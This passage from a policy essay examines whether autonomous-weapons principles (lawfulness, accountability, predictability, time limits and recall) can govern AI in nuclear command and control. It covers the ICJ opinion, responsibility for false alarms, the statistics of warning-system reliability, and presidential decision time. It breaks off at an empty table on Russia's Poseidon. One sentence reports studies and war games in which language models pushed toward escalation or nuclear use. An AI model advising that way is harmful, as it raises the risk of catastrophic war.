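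The International Court of Justice considered the question in a 1996 advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. All the judges agreed that any use of nuclear weapons must be compatible with the law of armed conflict. They split seven to seven on whether it could be, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, used his casting vote. The court found that nuclear use would "generally" be contrary to that law, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme cases of self-defence, when a state's "very survival" was at stake.

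The judges were more sceptical of nuclear use than the close vote suggests. Three of the seven who voted against this paragraph did so because they thought it too permissive, so ten of the fourteen regarded nuclear use as at least generally unlawful. Crawford (2026), in *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, takes the exception to mean that customary law probably does not prohibit nuclear use in such an extreme case. That goes further than the court, which left the question open.

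The exception is odd because it combines two branches of law. One governs when a state may use force, and requires self-defence to be a necessary and proportionate response to an armed attack. The other, humanitarian law, governs how the fighting is conducted and binds both sides equally, regardless of who started the war or who is losing it, so an attacker's desperation does not make a hospital a lawful target. If a state's survival could excuse a breach of humanitarian law, a national leader would have a legal argument that no user of an autonomous weapon has.

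Britain had argued before the court that some nuclear attacks might cause few civilian casualties, such as those using a small weapon against warships at sea or troops in a thinly populated area. The judges were not persuaded, observing that no government had specified the circumstances that would justify such a limited use or shown that it would not escalate into a much larger one. The risk of escalation was therefore relevant to whether a strike could be lawful, as well as to whether it was wise.

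The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further than the court. In a 2023 statement to the General Assembly, it said it was "extremely doubtful" that anyone could ever use nuclear weapons in accordance with humanitarian law. Most international statements on military AI insist on compliance with that law. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) quotes the Red Cross's view and suggests that this requirement may be redundant as a red line for nuclear forces, since it is hard to imagine a nuclear strike that would not cross it.

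The United States disagrees. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual states that no general rule prohibits nuclear weapons and that the law of war governs their use as it does that of conventional weapons. Commanders must direct them at military objectives and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. On this view, a nuclear strike raises the same legal questions as a strike by a loitering munition, and human control serves the same purpose in both.

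Britain and France hold a more complicated position. Additional Protocol I of 1977 is the main treaty on the conduct of attacks. It sets out in detail the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution that participants in the autonomous weapons talks constantly cite. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the rules the Protocol introduced did not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons. When France joined in 2001, it declared more broadly that the Protocol's provisions concern only conventional weapons. The United States signed the Protocol with an understanding similar to Britain's but never ratified it.

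Both countries remain bound by some legal limits under these declarations. The British one refers to rules that the Protocol "introduced", so older customary rules, such as the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, still apply. But governments disagree about which rules were new, including whether the Protocol's ban on attacking civilians in reprisal was already law. This matters a great deal to a government considering whether it may destroy a city in retaliation for losing one. A British commander using an autonomous weapon and a British prime minister ordering a nuclear strike would therefore be bound by different rules, and a promise that human control will ensure compliance would mean less for the nuclear strike.

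### What control can ensure

On the strictest view, no nuclear use could comply with the law, so the only way for a leader to ensure compliance is to refuse to launch. With an autonomous weapon, a person's judgement separates lawful attacks from unlawful ones. On this view, judgement could not do the same for nuclear weapons, because even a perfectly attentive leader with good information and plenty of time could only give an unlawful order to launch. Some diplomats worry that talk of human control makes nuclear use seem legitimate. This view supports their worry, because a strike could meet every condition of control and still be a crime.

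If all nuclear use is unlawful, as the strict view holds, human control would still help to prevent it, since a person can refuse to launch and an automatic system might not. But a government could prevent it better by making launches slower or giving more people the power to refuse. If only a few uses are lawful, such as a small weapon used against a fleet far from land, a leader would have lawful and unlawful options to distinguish. Most of the large strikes that nuclear forces exist to carry out would still be unlawful.

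Government lawyers can reply that reviewing the plans is useful even if it remains unsettled whether any nuclear strike can be legal. They can remove a target, insist on a smaller warhead, or have planners set the weapon to explode high enough that the fireball does not touch the ground, which greatly reduces local fallout. Someone who thinks every nuclear strike is illegal can still prefer one that kills 10,000 people to one that kills a million. In 2013 the Obama administration publicly required all American nuclear plans to apply the principles of distinction and proportionality. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2017 that if a president ordered an illegal strike, he would tell the president so and the two would work out legal options.

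This reply is partly persuasive, but proportionality has few fixed limits when the stakes are so high. If the target is a group of missiles that could kill ten million people, lawyers might accept the deaths of a million civilians to destroy them. Nobody outside government can check how they make that judgement, because the plans are secret.

Advance review also leaves two gaps. First, the facts may change after the review. The silos may be empty by then, for example. Second, lawyers can check a list of targets years ahead, but they cannot know whether the president will have a right to use force at all on the day. A president who ordered an approved option against a country that had not attacked, and was not about to, would be starting an illegal war with a plan that had passed legal review. The approval could even make it harder for an officer who doubted the order to object, because the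 officer would know that lawyers had cleared every target.

This second gap concerns what a leader should judge. The user of an autonomous weapon usually acts within a war that someone else chose to fight, so the relevant law is humanitarian law. A national leader who orders a nuclear strike may also be deciding whether the country goes to war. That decision raises the legal questions of whether there has been an armed attack, and whether a nuclear response is necessary and proportionate to what is needed to stop it. These questions are much closer to the ones a leader already has to answer, but the autonomous weapons framework was not meant for them and largely omits them.

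Crawford's proposed code of conduct for NC3 covers both branches of law. States would set out in advance what they count as an armed attack and whether they believe they may act against an imminent one. They would specify how they select targets, assess civilian harm, and cancel or suspend a strike. They would also have to consider neutral countries, since fallout can cross borders. Legal advisers would take part at every stage, from peacetime targeting to the decision to strike.

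A lawyer at the decision would help most when the leader is considering nuclear use with no missiles in flight and there is time for an argument. With ten minutes or less, the lawyer might be able to raise one objection. It would have to be a question prepared beforehand, such as whether the enemy has already emptied the silos.

Crawford also wants launch crews to learn that they must refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to commit genocide. Yet the same code says that crews must be confident that any order they receive is lawful. Training people to do both is difficult. The launch message does not give the president's reasons for the order or indicate whether anyone considered the civilians near the target. Unlike a drone operator watching a video feed, who may have grounds to call off an attack, a launch crew almost never will. People who can see the reasons for the strike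 therefore have to make the legal judgement earlier.

### Who would answer for a nuclear strike

Human control is also meant to ensure that someone is accountable. Philosophers say that autonomous weapons can create a "responsibility gap". If a munition mistakes an ambulance for a military lorry, the commander did not choose the ambulance, the programmer may not have been able to foresee the error, and punishing the machine would be pointless. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the drones then broke the law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law governs human decisions and that new rules must reach beyond an individual's intent.

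The gap is much narrower for nuclear weapons. In the United States the president has to prove his identity before anyone will transmit a launch order, so there would be little doubt about who gave it. He would also know that he was ordering a nuclear strike and roughly what it would do. Responsibility is somewhat less clear when a council decides, particularly if all its members must agree, but the members are few and easy to identify.

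A leader who ordered an unlawful nuclear strike would be hard to prosecute. International criminal law applies to nuclear use in principle, and Crawford explains that a strike could amount to a war crime, a crime against humanity or genocide. But a serving head of state has immunity in the courts of other countries. The International Criminal Court does not recognise that immunity, but only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Britain and France, are members, and France declared on joining that the court's rules on war crimes cover only conventional weapons. The court can also try crimes committed on a member's territory, but someone would first have to arrest the leader. In domestic courts, an American president could rely on the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that presidents have broad immunity for official acts.

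National investigations would be no easier. In its 2024 proposal for rules on autonomous weapons, Pakistan called for an effective national mechanism for oversight, investigation and redress. Such a body could investigate a lieutenant who misused a drone, but it could hardly investigate the prime minister and senior generals after a nuclear war, even if it survived.

Blame is hardest to assign after a false alarm. Software might report a missile attack with high confidence, the duty officers might find nothing to contradict it, and the president might order retaliation before anyone discovers the mistake. The president would have honestly believed that the country was under attack, and the law generally judges commanders on what they knew at the time. The officers could point out that they followed procedure, and the engineers could show that the software passed its tests and that none of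 them decided to launch anything. It would be clear who gave the order, but it might be impossible to find anyone who is to blame for the error behind it.

In this case the responsibility gap arises from the information that reaches the leader rather than from the selection of the target. The law on command responsibility does not close it. Superiors can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they order or fail to prevent or punish, but no equivalent rule makes an adviser or a software designer liable because a leader relied on their mistaken advice. They might be guilty of aiding a crime if they knew they were contributing to one, but in a false alarm they would not know.

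The state itself would still be responsible. Crawford notes that under the general law of state responsibility, a state answers for its officials' breaches even when they exceed their authority, and owes reparation for the harm. That gives governments a reason to test their systems well, although reparation would do little to remedy the destruction of a city.

Governments could reduce the gap by settling beforehand who answers for each part of the system. In January 2025 the French armed forces ministry's defence ethics committee recommended clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, whatever functions an AI system performs. Su and colleagues surveyed statements on military AI and found that they consistently emphasised human responsibility. They also found a 2021 Chinese proposal that each state create its own accountability mechanism. For early warning, governments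 could require a named official to certify each piece of software before it enters service, record its known weaknesses and make sure that the people who brief the leader understand them. An inquiry into a false alarm, including one that a duty officer caught in time, could then start with that official and the record.

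## Predictability when the event has almost never happened

An official who certifies warning software needs grounds for believing it will work. The autonomous weapons talks discussed this problem under the term "predictability". The experts' final report no longer contains the word "predictable", but attackers still have a legal duty to limit their weapons' effects, which requires them to foresee those effects.

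### What the word covers

People call a weapon predictable when it behaves as its makers specified, when its user can foresee its effects, or when its user understands its limits, that is, when it is likely to go wrong. A weapon can be predictable in one of these senses but not in another. The munition that hunts radars behaves as specified if it dives whenever it picks up a signal that matches its target profile. If the signal comes from a civilian radar, the staff may not have foreseen the effect. If they knew that the munition could mistake a civilian radar for a target, they understood its limits and could have checked the area for civilian radars before launch.

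The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) separates reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular circumstance. It also distinguishes knowing the process by which a system works from knowing the outcome. The outcome is somewhat uncertain with any autonomous weapon. Machine learning makes the process uncertain too, because users often cannot tell how the software got from its input to its output.

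*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pairs predictability with "understandability". UNIDIR's (2021) summary is that AI should do what people expect it to do, and for intelligible reasons. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) adds that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable, because both depend on who is using the system and where. A system may be predictable to the engineer who built it and tests it on a range, but not to an officer who first saw it last month and is using it in a war.

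### Trials and repeated use

Most existing autonomous weapons perform fairly simple tasks. The ICRC cites a SIPRI survey that found 49 of them, mainly used to protect ships, bases and vehicles from incoming projectiles, and nearly all supervised by a human. An army can test such a defence by firing hundreds of practice rockets at it, in different weather and from different angles, and counting how many get through. Once the system is in service, every engagement adds to the record. The result of each one is visible within seconds, and even after a bad failure there are usually people left who can investigate it.

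Self-driving cars show how much repeated use can teach. Cummings (2026) explains in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* that these cars are now so numerous in the United States that regulators require companies to report crashes in which some form of automation was engaged. San Francisco had enough of these crashes for an analysis of the reports to identify four general types, one of which involved missed detections.

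Testing still leaves gaps. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that autonomous systems need data that match the data used to develop them, and that war constantly upsets this match. Some failures are therefore both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If a camera mistakes trees for civilians during testing, soldiers know to watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, they have no reason to doubt it until the shooting is over. The army then knows about the error and can watch for it. Regular use gradually reveals a weapon's unknown weaknesses in this way, with a loss of life that is terrible but limited.

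### What governments can and cannot test

Engineers can test much of the machinery in a nuclear force. Governments fire missiles without live warheads and measure how many arrive and how accurately. Crews rehearse launches, and communications staff send practice messages. Warning satellites regularly observe space launches, missile tests and missiles fired in conventional wars, so engineers can learn a good deal about how reliably the satellites detect large rockets.

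Nobody has tested a warning system on a real nuclear attack. The two attacks of 1945 came from aircraft, against a country with no missile warning system. So nobody knows how well the software and the warning teams would assess hundreds of missiles at once, perhaps while an enemy jammed the satellites and attacked the radars. Detecting a rocket is also easier than establishing that it carries a nuclear warhead, is heading for one's own country and was launched on purpose.

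The effects of nuclear use are only partly foreseeable. Scientists know from test explosions what blast and heat do to buildings at a given distance, and they can estimate fallout from the wind. But a leader would care most about how the enemy responds. A limited strike might end a war or start a much larger exchange. Missile tests cannot show which would happen, and no state has ever used a nuclear weapon against another that could retaliate with its own.

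The requirement that users understand the system's limits also fits nuclear use poorly. An air defence crew can work with the same equipment for months and learn its quirks. A national leader might face one serious alert in a career, or none, and would have to rely on what other people know about the system.

The lack of experience is a bigger problem for machine learning, because the software needs examples to learn from. SIPRI's 2024 paper finds that the small number of real nuclear crises raises the risk of errors and unpredictable results if governments use advanced AI for decision support. The few crises that did occur may also be poor guides to a world with nine nuclear-armed states. Governments are deliberately vague about what would provoke them to use nuclear weapons, so even a complete archive of their statements would not show their thresholds. Developers could add classified material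 to the training data, but then fewer people could check what the software had learned.

According to Su and colleagues, developers are turning to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, because data are scarce. They report that several studies and war games found such models could contribute to escalation or nuclear use. More capable models may give better advice, but people still could not check that advice against the outcomes of real nuclear crises, the way they can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather.

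A government could use software that follows written rules instead of machine learning. SIPRI describes such software as predictable and transparent, and reports that some experts expect nuclear-armed states to stay with it because the consequences of failure are so grave. Written rules make the software's process easier to predict, but they help much less in predicting the outcome. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green note in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that rule-based systems often perform well in predictable settings and poorly in novel ones, and few situations would be more novel than a nuclear attack.

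### An illustration: how long a clean record must be

A simple calculation shows why experience cannot do for nuclear warning what it does for air defence. Suppose a system has the same chance, *p*, of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing a perfect record:

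(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If a munition passes 300 trials in a row, its failure rate is probably below 1%. A busy test range could run that many trials in a few weeks.

Suppose a government wants to show that its warning system produces fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 days. If each day counts as a trial, it needs about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Nuclear weapons have not existed for that long. The standard is not especially strict, since it would allow a false alarm every 27 years on average. If one false alarm occurred, the government would need about 47,000 days in all, or 130 years, to reach the same confidence.

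The problem is worse in practice because nobody runs the same software for 82 years. Strictly speaking, each significant update creates a new system with no track record. Running ten copies side by side would not cut the time to eight years, because the copies would monitor the same sky and share the same faults. Anyone who proposes a numerical safety threshold for nuclear systems has to explain how a government could show it had met the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues note that the possible consequences make it hard even to decide how safe is safe enough.

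These figures concern only false alarms. To show from experience that a system detects at least 99% of attacks, a government would need to observe about 300 real attacks and detect every one, but it has observed none. Days without an attack don't show that the system can detect one, because a disconnected detector would also produce no false alarms on those days.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, discusses a philosophical version of this problem. A soldier in a tank sees civilians on a data feed that has always been accurate. An enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one, but by coincidence there really are civilians outside. The soldier's belief is true and seems well founded, but it is not knowledge, because the feed would have shown civilians even if the street had been empty. Devitt is applying Robert Nozick's account, under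 which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. A warning system that has correctly reported "no attack" for decades gives little evidence of what it would report during one.

### A second illustration: what an alert is worth

Suppose that engineers somehow knew a sensor's error rates exactly. A leader would still not know how likely an attack was when the alarm went off. Let the sensor detect 99% of attacks and give one false alarm per 1,000 days. These numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them with the "prior", the chance of an attack that day as judged before the alert:

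chance of attack after an alert = (0.99 × prior) ÷ (0.99 × prior + 0.001 × (1 − prior))

If the prior is 1 in 100,000, an alert means about a 1% chance of attack. Over 100,000 days, there would be on average one attack, which the sensor would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. If the prior is 1 in 100, perhaps because the two countries are already at war, the same number of days would contain 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and give 99 false alarms, so the same signal from the same equipment would mean about a 91% chance of attack.

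The next table gives the chance that an attack is under way, given an alert, for different priors and false alarm rates. The detection rate is fixed at 99%.

| Chance of attack that day, before the alert | One false alarm per 100 days | One per 1,000 days | One per 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

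Making the sensor ten times less prone to false alarms has almost the same effect as making the prior ten times higher. That improvement would be a considerable engineering achievement and, by the earlier calculation, would take 82 years to demonstrate, yet two advisers could easily disagree about the prior by a factor of 100.

The prior is a political judgement. It depends on what the other government wants, whether it has put its forces on alert, and whether it has any reason to think striking first would help. A satellite provides no information about these. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided that a 1983 alert was false, later put the odds that it was real at 50/50, according to Horowitz and colleagues. If the alert had come from the invented sensor, those odds would imply a prior of about 1 in 1,000.

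History does not supply the prior either. About 29,700 days have passed since the bombing of Nagasaki without another nuclear attack. If every day had carried the same independent risk, the 3/*n* rule would put that risk below about 1 in 10,000. The true figure could be that high or a thousand times lower, and an average over eight decades is a poor guide to the risk on the worst day of a particular crisis. Conflict-forecasting software might provide an estimate, but the United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* warns that such systems often produce probabilities without explanation. A president who used one could be combining an unexplained forecast with a warning from a system that had never been tested in a real attack.

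In a crisis, the false alarm rate may also rise along with the prior. The other side may hold more exercises, move its missiles and jam sensors, and nervous commanders may ask for more sensitive settings to avoid missing an attack. If the prior rises to 1 in 100 while false alarms become ten times as frequent, an alert means a 50% chance of attack, compared with 91% if the false alarm rate had stayed the same. More sensitive settings are tempting because, as Horowitz and colleagues explain, nuclear forces must always be ready to launch but must never launch by accident, and measures that help with one aim can undermine the other.

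Leaders also need to know what a stated level of confidence refers to. "High confidence" could mean that the sensor has almost certainly seen a rocket, or that the country is almost certainly under attack. If the software's estimate already accounts for political tension, and the president then adds his own suspicions about the enemy, he counts the same evidence twice.

A 1% chance of attack is still serious. In the illustration, the alert has made an attack about a thousand times more likely than it seemed before. That is a good reason to wake people and look for more evidence, but a very poor reason to launch, because in 99 cases out of 100 there would be no attack and the launch would start a war.

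### Simulation, replay and testing in parts

Defenders of nuclear warning systems can reasonably say that the 82-year calculation ignores the methods engineers have for learning about events they cannot observe.

Simulation is the most flexible method. A team can test its software against thousands of simulated attacks, including large ones with jamming and broken radars, and find out which it misses. This is a good way to find faults but much less useful for showing that none remain, because the simulation includes only enemy actions that its designers thought of. SIPRI describes a related risk, that an AI running a war game may repeat known information and offer no new insight. Thirty thousand simulated days without a false alarm put a limit on the false alarm rate in the simulator, but applying that limit to the real world requires an argument that the two are similar enough.

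Simulation can sometimes make up for a lack of real events. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its laboratories relied heavily on computer models to judge whether old warheads would still work. But they could check the models against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. A simulated nuclear attack can't be checked this way, because there is no comparable record of real attacks.

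Historical replay tests a new program on real sensor recordings. A government that has kept 40 years of them can run some 14,600 days through the program in far less time. If there were no false alarms, that would put the false alarm rate below about one in 5,000 days, which is better evidence than any new system could gather in service. The developers must not have used the same recordings to build or adjust the program, since it may then work well only on those recordings. The recordings also come from older sensors and cover older missiles, and because they include no nuclear attacks, they can't be used to estimate how many the program would miss.

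Replay works less well for software that advises on decisions. Historians know what happened after President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but not what would have happened if he had bombed the missile sites. The record therefore cannot show whether a program that recommended bombing was right or wrong. A language model has also been trained on accounts of how the crisis ended, so its good advice about 1962 may reflect memory more than judgement.

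Testing a system in parts can produce large amounts of data quickly. If ten components must all work, and trials show that each does so 99.9% of the time, the whole chain should work about 99% of the time. This calculation is valid only if the components fail independently. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line in 2007, a software fault knocked out their navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Multiplying the separate failure rates of those systems would have made such an event seem practically impossible.

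The roughly 250 systems in American NC3 can interact in many ways that no test of a single part would reveal. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions can create unintended risks, and that backup systems, the usual remedy, can add complexity or weaken human oversight. Exercises that run the entire chain at once can catch some of these problems. But participants usually know they are in an exercise, and a government can't safely hide this from the people who control nuclear weapons.

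Together these methods can give good evidence about how a system detects launches and how often it raises false alarms in peacetime. They give much less evidence about performance under a real attack, and none about the prior. Spazian and colleagues describe the paradox that a particular failure may be impossible to anticipate, yet people can anticipate that some failure will come, since all autonomous systems fail. A government can therefore plan for a false alarm without knowing what will cause it. It can also tell its leaders, well before any crisis, which of the system's performance figures come from real launches and which come only from simulations.

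## Limits on time and the power to intervene

Even if a government cannot rule out false alarms, it can still give its leader time to discover that an alarm is false. Time also comes up in the autonomous weapons talks, but there the concern is that a weapon might run for too long.

The thirty-minute limit on the radar-hunting munition, for example, keeps the commander's judgement about who is nearby from going out of date. Like the limit on area and the abort command, it is designed for cases where a person decides first and things may change while the machine is operating.

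Ballistic missiles already meet the limits on time and area. They land within about half an hour of launch, and they fly to coordinates that someone chose in advance, so they never search an area. A treaty could cap the operating time of nuclear missiles at one hour, but the ballistic missiles now in service would already comply, so the cap would give leaders no more time to think.

The area limit has a rough nuclear equivalent. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other day to day, and the United States set its own missiles to land in the open ocean if launched by accident. Crews can restore the real targets within minutes, so the change offers no protection once a president has ordered a launch.

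The user of an autonomous munition can usually judge without hurry and worries about what will change afterwards, whereas a president who hears of incoming missiles may have to judge before the facts are known. A nuclear rule with the same purpose as the time limit on autonomous weapons would therefore set a minimum time to decide.

### The minutes in two attacks

Suppose an American president wants to be able to fire the land-based missiles before enemy warheads reach their silos. The time available is:

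time to decide = flight time − detection − assessment − consultation − time to get the missiles away

The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and says that missiles from submarines closer to the American coast might arrive in half that time. Radar can confirm a missile from Russia about ten minutes after its launch. A 1975 RAND report, cited by the National Security Archive, estimated that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

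The other figures in the table are assumptions: one minute for satellites to detect the launch, three for the president to join a call and hear the options, and, in the submarine case, three for a hurried assessment.

| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection by satellite | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment, including radar | 9 | 3 |
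| Consultation and briefing | 3 | 3 |
| Order, launch and escape of US missiles | 7 | 7 |
| **Left for the decision** | **10** | **1** |

Published estimates of how much time a US president would have to decide how to respond to a Russian attack range from two or three minutes to twelve. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, gave a maximum of ten in The Japan Times (2017). An issue brief from NTI, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gives at most twelve. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives two or three because confirming that the attack is real takes up so much of the missiles' half-hour flight. If it took five extra minutes to reach the president, Blair's maximum would be halved and no time would remain under Lewis's estimate.

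The submarine case may also involve a different deadline. A submarine off the Atlantic coast might aim its first missiles at Washington instead of the silos, which are much further inland. The president would then have to decide before the attack killed him or cut him off from his forces. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, call an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time.

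Better software may help less than it seems. Su and colleagues mention that AI could detect attacks faster and so give leaders longer to respond, but most of the nine minutes of assessment in the first column are spent waiting for the missile to come into a radar's view, which software can't speed up. Software could save those minutes only if leaders agreed to act on satellite data alone, giving up radar as a second, independent source. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning from the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto that the speed of AI could instead shorten the time for decisions and leave fewer chances to calm a crisis.

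Neighbouring states have even less time. India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan during their conflict in May 2025, and one strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Nobody can detect, assess and consult in that time. Such a state can give its leader time only by ensuring that he does not have to respond before the missile lands.

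### How launch on warning creates the deadline

The deadline in the table applies if the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. If he is willing to lose them, the flight time no longer limits his decision. He can "ride out" the attack, absorbing it and responding later with the forces that survive.

The military case for launching early rested partly on the short flight times in the table's second column. According to the National Security Archive, a 1968 history from Strategic Air Command, which then ran US bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. A critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but said "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

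The United States could ride out an attack and still retaliate, because submarines on patrol are hard to find and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. The president might lose most of the 400 or so land-based missiles, but he would have hours or days to find out who had attacked and with what, or whether anyone had attacked at all. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that waiting lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but that any nuclear detonation on American soil would still be catastrophic. Launching early would not prevent the first of those detonations, because the enemy's missiles would already be in flight.

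Congress ordered a study of decision time in its defence act for fiscal year 2019. The House of Representatives had first wanted the study to examine a smaller role for launch under attack, and a compromise with the Senate broadened the question. Chambers and colleagues, who carried out the work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, interviewed 33 experts and ran two table-top exercises. They advised the government to keep the ability to launch promptly, and identified three situations in which it might be useful:

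- **Restoring deterrence.** An enemy has used nuclear weapons in a regional war, and the United States wants to respond before it uses more. The pressure would build over hours or days, with no precise deadline.
- **Destroying enemy weapons.** The enemy is about to fire, and a strike could reduce the number of weapons it launches. The president might have minutes or hours.
- **Avoiding the loss of American forces.** An attack is about to destroy the missiles or the means of commanding them.

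The ability to ride out an attack removes the deadline only in the third situation. Chambers and colleagues themselves describe American forces as highly survivable, which weakens the argument for rushing to save the silo missiles. In the second situation the deadline comes from the enemy's weapons, and no change in American forces would remove it. If North Korea were fuelling a missile aimed at Seoul, waiting could lead to a great many deaths. The study concludes, however, that the harm and risks of a large strike of this kind against Russia or China would most likely be out of proportion to American interests.

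Supporters of prompt launch also argue that the option does no harm, because the president can always decline to use it. The Congressional Research Service reports their view that a president would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That is plausible in peacetime, but in a severe crisis the same warning would seem much less ambiguous, and the president would also be told that 400 missiles were about to be lost. The president could legally wait, but the posture would still create pressure to act.

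For these reasons, a minimum time to decide works better as a standard for designing forces than as a rule for a crisis. No president would feel bound by a rule to wait an hour while incoming missiles destroyed his forces. A government could instead require that its weapons, its leaders and the links between them survive an attack well enough for a decision taken a day later to be as effective as one taken in ten minutes. The requirement has to cover the command system because surviving weapons are of little use if nobody with the authority to use or withhold them is alive and in contact.

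A fixed delay is more practical when the leader starts the process and no missiles are in flight. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order in a war that Congress had not declared. Even a few hours' delay would let advisers object and lawyers examine the case for war. But the attacker would lose some surprise and might miss a chance to strike weapons that the enemy was preparing to use.

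AI could also undermine the design standard without entering the command system. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which warned that AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous systems could make American missile submarines easier to find, and argued for adding mobile land-based missiles as a safeguard. If submarines became vulnerable, a leader who can now wait before deciding might face a deadline.

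### The promise of "sufficient time"

In July 2022 France, Britain and the United States made a public commitment that resembles a minimum time for decisions. Their working paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as quoted by Su and colleagues, refers to policies and procedures that allow leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. The sentence does not mention AI, but Su and colleagues read it as implying some restraint in bringing AI into nuclear command, and as a reason for backup measures.

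The commitment addresses the right problem, since it concerns the quality of the decision as well as who makes it. But it doesn't specify how much time is enough, or for which kind of crisis. Ten minutes might be enough to choose from a list of prepared strikes, but hardly enough to find out whether a warning is false, consult allies and consider the consequences.

The promise is also much easier for Britain and France to keep than for the United States. Britain relies entirely on submarines and says that the one on patrol is normally at several days' notice to fire. France relies on submarines and aircraft. Neither has land-based missiles that it would have to launch before an incoming attack destroyed them. The United States made the same promise while keeping a posture that could leave its president ten minutes or less to decide. It could argue that the president may always choose to wait,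 but then "sufficient time" depends on his willingness to lose the silo missiles.

A more useful version would have each government state how long its leader could wait after a warning without losing the ability to retaliate. Governments might refuse to publish the figure, since it would reveal how vulnerable they think their forces are. They could still calculate it in secret and check whether it has gone up or down after each change to a weapon or a piece of software.

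### Recall and abort

Only some nuclear weapons allow an attack to be interrupted after it has begun. Crews can turn a bomber around hours after take-off. Both the U.S. Department of Defense and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which favours smaller arsenals, count this among the advantages of bombers. A bomber can be recalled only until its crew drops a bomb or releases a cruise missile.

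During the Cold War, Strategic Air Command's bombers on a nuclear mission flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so a radio failure meant no attack. The abort command on the radar-hunting munition gives weaker protection, because it works only if a message gets through. But bombers are vulnerable on the ground. The United States took its bombers off daily nuclear alert in 1991, so a surprise attack could destroy many of them before takeoff.

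Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and according to Warrior Maven, a defence website, crews cannot destroy an intercontinental one in flight. By design, missiles in service lack the devices that let safety officers blow up test missiles that veer off course. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed fitting such devices to operational missiles to deal with unauthorised launches.

A destruct device could be valuable if a false alarm led to a launch. In the first column of the table, the president must decide by minute 23. If it takes three minutes to send the order and fire, his missiles leave at minute 26 and land at about minute 56. By about minute 30 he would know that no warheads had arrived, which would leave him more than twenty minutes to destroy his missiles and telephone Moscow. However, Russia would have detected the launch and might be preparing its response.

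The usual objection to a destruct device is that an enemy who stole the codes could disable the whole force, and that even suspecting such a theft would weaken deterrence. Frankel thought that secure codes could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The device could also tempt a president to launch early, believing he could change his mind. On balance it would probably help in a false alarm, but it is a poor substitute for having time to wait, because it depends on a frightened adversary staying calm for half an hour.

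With existing missiles, any intervention has to come before launch, so the people on the emergency call matter more than any switch on the weapon. Chambers and colleagues recommend that the procedure for the shortest deadlines should not pressure the president to decide. Following this advice would mean briefing him on the consequences of waiting as carefully as on the strike options, and treating silence or a broken connection as a decision not to launch.

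### Poseidon: a nuclear weapon that travels for days

The limits from the autonomous weapons talks apply directly when a long time passes between the human decision and the explosion. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, may be such a case. Many claims about it are unconfirmed, as are many about Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation after an attack had destroyed the leadership.

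| | On the public record | Reported or unknown |
|---|---|---|
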